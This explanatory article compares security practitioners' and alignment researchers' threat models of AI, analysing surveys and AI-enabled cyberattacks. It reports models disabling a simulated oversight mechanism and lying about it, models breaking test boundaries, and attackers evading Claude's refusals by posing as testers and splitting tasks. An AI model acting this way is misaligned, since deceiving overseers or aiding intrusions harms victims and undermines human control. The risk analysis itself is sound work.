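# AI takeover or near-term AI risks? How security practitioners and alignment researchers judge the threat

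## What a threat model is and what the two sides mean by AI risk

Security practitioners and AI alignment researchers often disagree about which harms from artificial intelligence should take priority. Security practitioners protect computer systems, organisations or states. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Practitioners are usually said to worry about near-term risks, meaning harms that current AI systems or modest extensions of them already cause or could cause within a few years, and to doubt that AI will ever take over or wipe out humanity. Many alignment researchers think takeover is the threat everyone should plan around. Surveys only partly support this account of the two groups.

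Each side reasons from a threat model, which is a structured account of what to protect, who or what threatens it, how harm could happen, and which defences matter most.

### The parts of a threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that looks at both the attack and the defence of something, whether a single piece of data or a whole computer system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen specialists, reduces the practice to four questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough.

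An asset is anything worth protecting. ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, includes people and other organisations in its definition for the health sector, as well as computers and software. An adversary is someone who means to harm the asset or profit from it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) lists hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders as adversaries. But harm can also occur without an adversary, so NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) uses the wider term "threat source", which covers human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as well as attack. In the guide's example, a server could go offline because of a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious or careless administrator, a hardware fault or a power cut.

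Capability is what the source of harm can do, and intent is what it is trying to do. A vulnerability is a weakness that allows the harm to happen, such as unpatched software or an organisation's failure to decide who may switch a system off. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens within a stated period and does damage, and impact is the size of that damage. NIST treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact but doesn't prescribe one formula for combining them. A control is anything that lowers likelihood or impact, such as a password or a backup.

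Likelihood is the part of the NIST guide that is hardest to apply to AI takeover. Analysts who follow the guide judge how likely an adversary is to attack from its intent, capability and choice of targets. For errors and breakdowns, they use historical evidence and other data. There is no record of AI takeovers from which to estimate a rate, and the two sides disagree about whether an AI system would have anything like intent.

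Some specialists think threat modelling is the wrong tool for such questions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that it suits only security, which protects a system from its surroundings, and not safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. She would place it inside a larger safety assessment. The looser usage, in which the AI system can itself be the source of harm, is now common in AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts worked on, lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

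The choice of threat model affects what gets funded. NIST expects organisations to use risk assessments when they fund security programmes, choose controls and decide whether a system may run. A threat that the model leaves out is unlikely to get a budget or monitoring. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues for putting more urgent harms ahead of extreme ones because researchers have limited resources. That ordering depends on which assets the threat model lists. Someone who lists "the future of humanity" will not rank a leak of billing data above a threat to it just because the leak would come sooner. The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against focusing too much on particular adversaries or assets, and advises drawing several models of the same system.

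### Misuse, accident, loss of control, takeover and extinction

In public debate, "doom" tends to refer to several different outcomes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A person's p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is hard to compare with anyone else's unless both say which outcomes they include.

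Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. A fraud investigator who sees scammers write their letters with a chatbot can take misuse very seriously and still consider the chatbot reliable, because it did what the scammers asked.

An accident is harm that nobody intended. The AI system may break down, or it may work as specified and still hurt someone. Because of the second case, Khlaaf objects to equating "safe" with "does what its designers intended." Someone can expect many accidents and still doubt that people will lose control of AI. A bank engineer, for example, may have dealt with a dozen faulty payments made by AI, all of which stopped when somebody closed the program.

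Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction, whether temporarily or permanently, but usage varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts cases by severity and persistence. It uses "deviation" for events that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can still contain at a cost, and "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes such as extinction. It also reports that in US cybersecurity guidance "loss of control" can refer to unauthorised access to personal data. A security officer and an alignment researcher could therefore use the same term for quite different events.

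Writers also differ over how quickly people might lose control of AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes one school that pictures a powerful system suddenly breaking out of a laboratory, and another that pictures society growing dependent on AI until people have little say.

Takeover is narrower than loss of control. It means that AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. If an AI program copied itself to rented servers and ran there for a week before engineers found it, it would be out of control for that week but would have power over almost nothing. Someone could expect many such episodes without expecting a takeover.

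Takeover also does not have to end in extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists a future in which people survive but matter little as one possible outcome of a permanent loss of control. A researcher might think this outcome likely and extinction unlikely.

These outcomes do not have to occur in order. Terrorists who designed a pathogen with AI's help could, at the extreme, kill everyone while every AI system involved obeyed its user. Someone could also instruct an AI system to undermine human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control.

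Misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended, is hard to classify for another reason. Lin and colleagues distinguish safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with a checksum, a short number computed from a message so that the recipient can detect random corruption. A checksum doesn't stop a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new one. Stopping a forger requires a code made with a secret key. By their definition, a misaligned AI system is a safety problem because no attacker is involved. But if the system also hid what it was doing, defences designed for random faults would fail against it, much as the checksum fails against the forger.

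### Who the practitioners and the alignment researchers are

The NIST guide is written for much of the security profession, including chief information officers, security managers, auditors, and penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. The profession also includes incident responders, vulnerability researchers and national security officials. They are trained to start from adversaries who exist. They study the tactics, techniques and goals of known attackers, and use past incidents to judge what is likely next. The method still allows for novelty, since NIST tells assessors to expect new vulnerabilities as technology changes and to treat every assessment as valid only for a time.

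Reasoning from the record can also lead people to dismiss AI doom outright. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that specialises in security, relies on examples of predicted catastrophes that never came, such as the population bomb and peak oil, and treats nuclear war as the only real existential risk. These examples are a good reason to be wary of people who predict disaster, but they are weak evidence about AI because whether each prediction came true depended on facts specific to it.

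Alignment research developed around AI systems that did not yet exist. According to Lin and colleagues, discussion of AI safety from the mid-2000s centred on how to keep hypothetical systems with general or superhuman intelligence controllable and beneficial. The focus on future systems persists. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. In the same exchange, Hubinger called the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising once AI systems improve their own successors. A security officer could accept all of this without changing their plan for the next twelve months.

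Alignment researchers also experiment on existing models. In one laboratory study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The two communities often disagree about how well such behaviour predicts what stronger systems will do.

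Some people belong to both groups. An AI company may run its own models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them from affecting anything outside. An engineer who tries to break out of that sandbox is doing security work for an alignment purpose. The two groups also share terms, sometimes with different meanings. In security, as Khlaaf points out, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers adopted the term for probing a model to see whether it will produce harmful text.

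### One hospital, two threat models

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent access to its patient records and appointment system. An agent is an AI model that can use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal by itself. This one reads notes, drafts letters and moves bookings.

The hospital's security team would first want to protect the records and keep the clinics open. It would also want to protect the accuracy of what the agent writes. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a threat model for agents that help diagnose Covid-19, lists accuracy as an asset because a false result can injure a patient. The team would then look for ways an attacker could get in. An outsider might hide instructions to the agent in a patient intake form, an attack called prompt injection. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) lists other weak points in healthcare agents, including exposed passwords, unrestricted network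 connections and security settings that become inconsistent across agents.

The team can measure the likelihood of some of these risks without waiting for a breach. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, ran 374,000 trials in which five language models worked on clinical tasks with 100 synthetic patient records. They planted marker strings among the patients' identifiers to detect when a model opened the identifiers and whether it then repeated them in its answer. On tasks that did not require identifiers, three of the models still opened them in 11% to 38% of trials. Claude Opus 4.8 never did, and GPT-5.5 did so only under the two loosest of four privacy policies.

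The strictest policy lowered the three models' rates to between 1.3% and 6.7%. Even then, 48% to 93% of the lookups left no identifier in the answer for a reviewer to notice. The most effective lure was a user's unsupported claim that somebody had approved the access. In a further test on one model, a check before each lookup cut access that left no identifier in the answer from 3.7% of trials to almost none. But the checker used the same rule that the researchers had used to sort the tasks, and a real hospital may not have such a rule. Tight rules also had a drawback, because under the second-strictest policy Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15% of the lookups its tasks required.

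The security team sees this as an access problem with familiar remedies. Someone focused on takeover would notice that overseers who read only the answers could not tell what the system had done. This lack of supervision would matter much more with a system that was trying to hide what it did. The result is not evidence of concealment, since a competent answer to a clinical question would leave the identifiers out anyway.

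The takeover-focused model covers what happens when more capable successors of the agent run in many hospitals, and in power grids and banks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a severe loss of control: an AI system must have the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A hospital can do little about the first two, but it influences the third by deciding which systems the agent may reach and what it may do there.

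| Part of the model | Security team | Someone focused on takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Patient records, accurate letters, working clinics | People's ability to direct, correct and switch off AI systems, in the hospital and beyond |
| Source of harm | Criminals, prying staff, careless users, faulty software | The AI system itself, or a person who turns it against its overseers |
| Capability | What attackers and the present agent can do | What later systems may be able to do, such as evade monitoring or carry out long plans |
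| Intent | Money or curiosity; none in an accident | A goal that the developers did not intend, with no need for malice |
| Vulnerability | Excessive access, hidden instructions, exposed passwords | Excessive access, unseen actions, staff who can no longer run the clinics without the agent |
| Likelihood | Past breaches and direct tests, over a year or so | Theory and laboratory experiments, over years or decades |
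| Impact | Leaked data, cancelled appointments, injured patients | At worst, permanent loss of human control or extinction |
| Control | Minimal permissions, checks before access, logs | The same, plus testing by the developer, limits on high-stakes uses and emergency shutdown plans |

The two threat models overlap most on vulnerability and control. Stix and colleagues, who write about loss of control up to and including extinction, recommend least privilege, the established security rule that a system should get only the access its task requires. A hospital that follows it makes progress on both models. The models differ most on the asset, and this difference affects spending. The security team can do most of its work inside the hospital, while the alignment researchers' model also requires work by AI developers and governments that no hospital could pay for or supervise.

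## What surveys show about practitioners' beliefs

The claim that most security practitioners doubt doomsday can mean at least three things: that they think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, that they expect people to keep control of AI, or that they rank other threats higher. A survey of US national security practitioners, published in September 2026, touched on all three and found mixed support for them. It is the best evidence available, although few participants were cybersecurity specialists.

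### The national security survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. The researchers sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Participants responded between 30 April and 15 July 2026, most through an online questionnaire and 16 in interviews. Of the 111, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. They included retired generals, diplomats, intelligence officials and former under secretaries.

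When the researchers asked for the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second, at 51%. Security flaws in AI systems tied for third with humans gradually ceding agency to AI, at 39% each. The first two results fit the usual picture of practitioners. The tie fits it less well, because respondents chose ceding agency, which alignment researchers think is one way people could lose control, as often as the security flaws that practitioners work on every day.

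The respondents also made forecasts about more extreme outcomes.

| Event | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Any year | Median best guess 2032; 80% expected it by 2035 |
| AI goes on to surpass humans significantly in all domains | Any year | Median best guess 2038; 20 people said it would never happen |
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median probability 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
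| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% |
| AI drives humanity extinct | Within 50 years | A majority gave a probability below 1% |

Most respondents expected human-level AI within a decade, so their doubts about extinction can't come mainly from a belief that AI progress will stall.

The median probability respondents gave for loss of control was 33%, meaning that half gave 33% or more and half gave 33% or less. Answers clustered towards the high and low ends, so few people gave a probability near the median. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, mistakenly reports the median as a share of respondents, stating that 33% expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. The institute's web summary, *AI and the Future of National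 Security*, makes the same mistake. This wording implies that two-thirds of respondents did not expect loss of control, but 87% of respondents thought there was at least a one in ten chance of it.

The press release and the web summary also describe the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". The full report omits those words when it describes the question and does not reproduce the questionnaire, so readers cannot tell which wording the respondents saw. The extra words make the question about something close to takeover. Respondents who did not see them could reasonably have counted an agent that broke out of its sandbox for an afternoon, which Stix and colleagues would class as a mere "deviation".

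The extinction answers suggest that many respondents had something milder in mind. Suppose someone gave a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years and a 1% chance of AI-driven extinction within fifty. To be consistent, they must put the chance of extinction following a loss of control at no more than 1 in 33, or about 3%. They therefore expect people either to regain control or to survive without it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not report which outcome their respondents expected, and an alignment researcher would regard only regaining control as good news.

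The question about catastrophe doesn't measure belief in takeover well either. Misuse on that scale would count, and so might a war started by a faulty AI warning. Since misuse topped the list of threats, many of the 26% may have been thinking of events like these. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe, so these respondents did not dismiss catastrophic risk, whatever cause they had in mind.

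Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to name a limit. The report's most quoted finding is that 61% put the risk at or above the limit they had set. But only 56 people gave usable answers on both the risk and their limit, so the 61% is about 34 people, less than a third of everyone surveyed. About nine of those 34 put the risk in the same range as their limit, so they did not necessarily think it was too high.

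When asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% of respondents wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. They were warier of AI that is both highly autonomous and general-purpose, the kind that features in takeover scenarios, and only 10% wanted developers to prioritize it.

About 39% of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, and the same share were sceptical. Only 5% were very confident. A practitioner who expects clear warnings can sensibly put off preparing for takeover, while one who doesn't has to decide sooner whether to prepare.

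Some respondents held very different views in their written comments. Several rejected organising policy around human-level or superhuman AI, and some blamed companies for bending the definitions to attract investment. Others feared that staff would lose their skills and stop noticing how much they had handed over to machines. It is unclear how common this second worry was. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in one passage that "most" respondents thought the security community took misalignment and the erosion of oversight too lightly, but in another they attribute the concern to "a smaller but insistent group".

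### The cybersecurity answers

Forty-two of the 111 also answered an optional set of questions about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Of these, 81% thought it very likely that AI would improve every defensive capability listed within five years, and 88% expected significant or transformational gains. Even so, 57% expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers.

Respondents worried mostly about speed and scale. Attacks that outpace defenders were among the top three challenges for 70% of them, the lower skill needed to mount an attack for 68%, and the volume of attacks for 57%. They considered the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws the most serious capability, with 52% calling it a critical risk, compared with 23% for novel attack techniques. One respondent said "I don't think AI systems will break security", and expected AI instead to be very good at finding the gaps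 most organisations already have.

Respondents held these views even though most had a high opinion of the technology. Of those who answered, 92% thought existing agents could find software vulnerabilities by themselves, and 82% thought these agents could match human experts on particular tasks.

The question closest to takeover was whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, 48% said it "depends entirely on implementation", and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. An engineer could give the middle answer about almost any system, since recovery always depends on whether somebody built in a way to shut it down. Still, if these respondents were sure that people can always shut an AI system down, more of them would presumably have expressed confidence.

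Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this regaining control of a "rogue" AI, but "rogue" implies more than the question asked. An automated scanner that probed the wrong company's network because somebody mistyped an address would also have exceeded its intended scope. Security staff who worry about "rogue AI" in this sense may be worrying about a malfunction, so their answers can't show whether they think an AI system might resist being stopped.

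The press release also overstates the cybersecurity results. In it, the Institute for Security and Technology says that 93% favoured mandatory regulation. But according to the full report, 93% favoured some kind of standard: 36% wanted federal minimum rules combined with sector-specific rules, 31% wanted sector-specific standards, and 26% wanted mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

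### Who answered the survey

The report acknowledges that the survey did not randomly sample any profession and that people who see AI as an important policy issue are probably over-represented. In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, describe the sample size as a guard against bias, but recruiting more people through the same networks would not remove this bias. All respondents were based in the United States.

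The respondents were also unusually close to the subject. More than 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on "AI risks and opportunities" in their jobs. That phrase covers people who promote AI as well as people who worry about it, so the 85% figure doesn't prove that the group leaned towards alarm. But because the respondents were so involved with AI, the survey provides little evidence about the typical network defender, who may rarely think about it.

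Only 16% of respondents named cybersecurity, including the protection of critical infrastructure, as an area of expertise. Even if that percentage refers to all 111 respondents, it is only about 18 people. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions as "mostly cybersecurity experts", which is hard to reconcile with that number. More than half of the 42 must have listed other fields, such as technology policy or defence. Their answers are useful as the views of informed officials, but they are weak evidence of what people who run security teams believe.

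The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, is not neutral on AI risk. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the report includes results that don't suit a campaign against superintelligence, such as low estimates of the likelihood of extinction. The funding seems to have influenced which questions the survey asked and which findings got the headlines more than it influenced the conclusions.

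The forecasts may also be imprecise. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each milestone in AI progress. Seventeen people gave years that were out of order, such as a later year for the 10% chance than for the 50%, and two more gave them in reverse order. Some respondents were evidently not used to expressing their beliefs as probabilities. The multiple-choice options were also always in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

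If the sample leaned towards people concerned about AI, its loss-of-control estimates are probably higher than a broader survey would produce. But respondents were doubtful about extinction despite any such lean, so a broader group of practitioners would probably be at least as doubtful, although nobody has checked.

The survey's timing may have skewed the results in the opposite direction. In July and August 2026, when the survey had closed or was about to close, several companies disclosed incidents in which AI models broke through test boundaries and acted against real systems. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that she was sure these incidents would have influenced the results.

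### Security staff in ordinary companies

Larger surveys of corporate security staff mostly cover tools and attacks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 1,500 security leaders by Darktrace, which sells AI-based security products. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the survey on its website. In it, 96% of respondents agreed that AI makes defenders faster. The survey also found that attackers were using AI to launch new kinds of attack in numbers that overwhelm security teams.

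Both findings suit a company that sells AI defences, since the second gives customers a reason to worry and the first a reason to buy. They may still be true, and they broadly agree with what IST's 42 cybersecurity respondents said. But neither bears on extinction or takeover, since a security chief could agree with both while holding any view about superintelligence.

### Whether AI researchers are more worried

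If security practitioners were unusual in doubting an AI doomsday, we would expect people who build and study AI to be noticeably more worried than them. The survey evidence on this depends heavily on the question asked.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they mostly are not. Karanam and colleagues at University College London hand-sorted 3,718 replies from AI researchers in more than 90 countries to one open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Malicious use came up in 10.6% of replies, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk appeared in 3.4%, the alignment or control of AI in 4.0% and human disempowerment in 1.0%. Together, these last three account for at most 8.4% of replies, since some replies may count under more than one heading.

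This is good evidence of what comes to researchers' minds first, but we can infer little from it about how likely they think extinction is. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction in thirty years might still name deepfakes as today's greatest worry. Judged the same way, researchers would seem relaxed about computer security too, because only 1.2% of replies mentioned AI's security risks and 0.9% mentioned fraud.

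A question about probability gives a very different impression. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of them gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. This result can't be compared directly with IST's apparently lower figure of 26% for a catastrophe by 2050, because IST specified more than 10 million deaths and a deadline. The Grace survey is also older, and first circulated in January 2024.

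Field's own survey is more useful for understanding the reasons behind these beliefs. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

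The professional groups differed on the steps of the takeover argument. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 for the statement that people can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly, while academics averaged 2.93 and industry staff 2.71. Safety researchers also disagreed more with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 compared with 3.57 for industry staff. The direction of these differences is believable, but their exact size is unreliable because safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, or no more than ten people, and most came from the same fellowship programme that supported Field's work.

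Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. One concept from that literature is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of the idea or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. The abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, which understates how many had. Respondents who knew the idea were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

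The correlation was weak, however, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People may also have read the literature because they were already concerned. When Field had participants read short texts, some of which argued for taking AI risk seriously, their views hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but it would probably have had a little more effect if ignorance were the main cause of doubt.

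None of these studies had AI researchers compare takeover with misuse on one scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It reports a Delphi study, run by a team based mainly at MIT, in which experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and revised their answers. The study began with 272 people working on AI risk in 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of risk, and panelists estimated probabilities only for those they claimed to know about.

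The panel estimated a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years, and about a 17% chance that misalignment would, if governments and companies added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimates fell to 12% and 9%. Like the national security respondents, the panel ranked misuse above misalignment, but only slightly. A third category, dangerous capabilities, scored about as high as weapons and cyberattacks, but it combines misuse, misalignment and accidents, so its score doesn't support either side of the dispute.

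Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe broadly, which makes these percentages less startling beside the IST results. Their definition covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally grave damage to society, such as a global collapse of democracy. A faulty AI-written update that shut down businesses around the world could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues contrast their results with forecasting tournaments, where estimates for AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. One of those tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

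The panel members were also specialists rating their own fields, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the numbers. Panel members disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no track record, such as misalignment. About 38% claimed expertise in the security vulnerabilities of AI systems, but the published results do not show whether they were more sceptical of misalignment than the rest. The study is also not wholly independent of the IST survey, because Tkeshelashvili is one of the study's many contributing authors.

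### Bruce Schneier's signature

Public statements can be misleading evidence of what security experts believe, though they may seem simpler to use than surveys. In May 2023, for example, Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on computer security, signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone counting signatures would have counted him as a security expert who feared extinction.

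Schneier signed the statement, but two days after it came out he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as placing AI in the same group as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He thought that matching the effort that goes into future pandemics was a very low bar. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

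His reasons are typical of the practitioners' case. He agreed with three other writers that runaway AI was probably a long way off and that more urgent harms deserved more weight. He also quoted his 2018 book, which argued that most of the security risks of intelligent machines already existed in simpler ones, and that people would see new dangers coming long before they arrived. But he did worry about catastrophes from AI and robots, because they act directly on the physical world and are open to what he calls class breaks, where a single flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same type. A catastrophe of this kind could happen without a hostile AI.

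Schneier wrote this in 2023, so it would be unfair to treat it as his judgment of 2026 systems. But it shows that a person can endorse a statement about extinction without expecting extinction, and the signatures on such statements don't reveal how many others signed without expecting it.

### Which version of the claim holds up

Survey evidence suggests that most US national security practitioners who work on AI think it very unlikely that AI will cause human extinction in the next fifty years. They rank misuse first among the threats. The evidence does not show that they expect people to stay in control of AI, since most of those surveyed saw a real chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. A quarter saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths.

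The claim has barely been tested among cybersecurity staff. They may well be more sceptical than national security officials, as their reputation suggests, but neither the IST survey nor Darktrace's published findings can confirm this. AI researchers do not provide a clear contrast either, since many of them also put misuse first, and many doubt that the extreme risks are as large as safety researchers believe.

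The biggest gap is in what practitioners believe about takeover itself. IST asked about AI operating outside human control, which might last only an hour, and about extinction, which a takeover need not involve. A practitioner who put the chance of extinction at 0.5% could put the chance of a permanent loss of human power at 20%, or at almost nothing, and the published answers would not show which. A better survey would ask practitioners and alignment researchers the same questions, with the same deadline, about both reversible and irreversible losses of control. It would also draw its practitioners from a membership list or a payroll, so that people with no particular interest in AI were as likely to be asked as everyone else.

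## The near-term threats practitioners put first

The cases that companies and governments have documented since late 2025 largely fit what practitioners said in the survey about misuse and the speed and scale of attacks. In most of them, attackers used familiar methods, and AI let them work faster or with less skill.

### Attackers who use AI

Attackers who break into a computer network usually start by looking for machines they can reach from the internet. They find a weakness in one and use it to get inside, then steal passwords or keys, move on to other machines, and copy the data they want. All of this used to take skilled people's time, but an AI agent can now do much of it if somebody connects it to the tools human hackers use.

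Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 the company found a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude is trained to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to work for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

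In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but this doesn't mean that Claude controlled that share of the operation. People still chose the targets and decided when to break in, which stolen passwords to use and what to take.

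Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can't easily check the account, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own logs. The account also ended by recommending AI for defence, which Anthropic sells. But the company was admitting that spies had used its product, and later cases make the account more believable.

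Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that criminals, political activists and other states' spies had adopted the same way of working. One group, whose activity fits public reporting on the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rewrote it until it no longer was. Defenders have long relied on detection to slow attackers down, because a group whose tools become known has to build new ones. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, at least in theory, rebuild faster than defenders can respond.

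Criminals also became faster. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords that developers had left in the code. In one intrusion, they used a stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

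Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools for an attack, usually malware. Only 6.5% had used it to get from one machine to another inside a victim's network, known as lateral movement. The typical attacker in the data wanted help preparing an attack and did not have Claude run it, as the Chinese group had.

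Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. Claude itself graded part of the risk score, and the sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also saw more accounts whose holders asked for help with tasks done only after a break-in, such as listing the user accounts on a network, which suggests that at least part of the change was real.

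### The attacks on US water systems

Water utilities run pumps and valves with programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that engineers often set up years ago and rarely touch. Some are reachable from the open internet. On 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency warned in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that attackers had been tampering with such controllers since 27 July. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The attackers changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The damage depended partly on whether staff could run the equipment by hand.

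The number of reported attacks kept rising. *Amid fears of Iranian cyberattacks, Michigan joins Minnesota* (Casey, 2026) reported attacks on more than 30 water systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, though an official said Michigan's were all operating safely. *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said officials suspected Iran-backed hackers. President Trump dismissed the suggestion that Iran was behind the Minnesota attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

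The FBI notice does not mention AI, but a separate warning by five US agencies does. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which the NSA (2026) announced on 19 August, the agencies said that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring software, against Siemens controllers in several industries, including water. They judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later.

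Neither warning establishes that AI caused the flooding or the loss of pressure, although the same people may have been behind both campaigns and may have used AI in July too. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the AI-generated script targeted a device that had "played a key role" in the water attacks. This is true of programmable logic controllers in general, but when the FBI issued its notice, it had seen the July tampering only on controllers made by a different manufacturer, Rockwell Automation.

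Security specialists told Sabin that AI has a more modest effect. Attackers once had to buy an industrial controller or study its manuals to learn how to tamper with it. AI shortens that work, they said, but attackers still exploit the same weaknesses.

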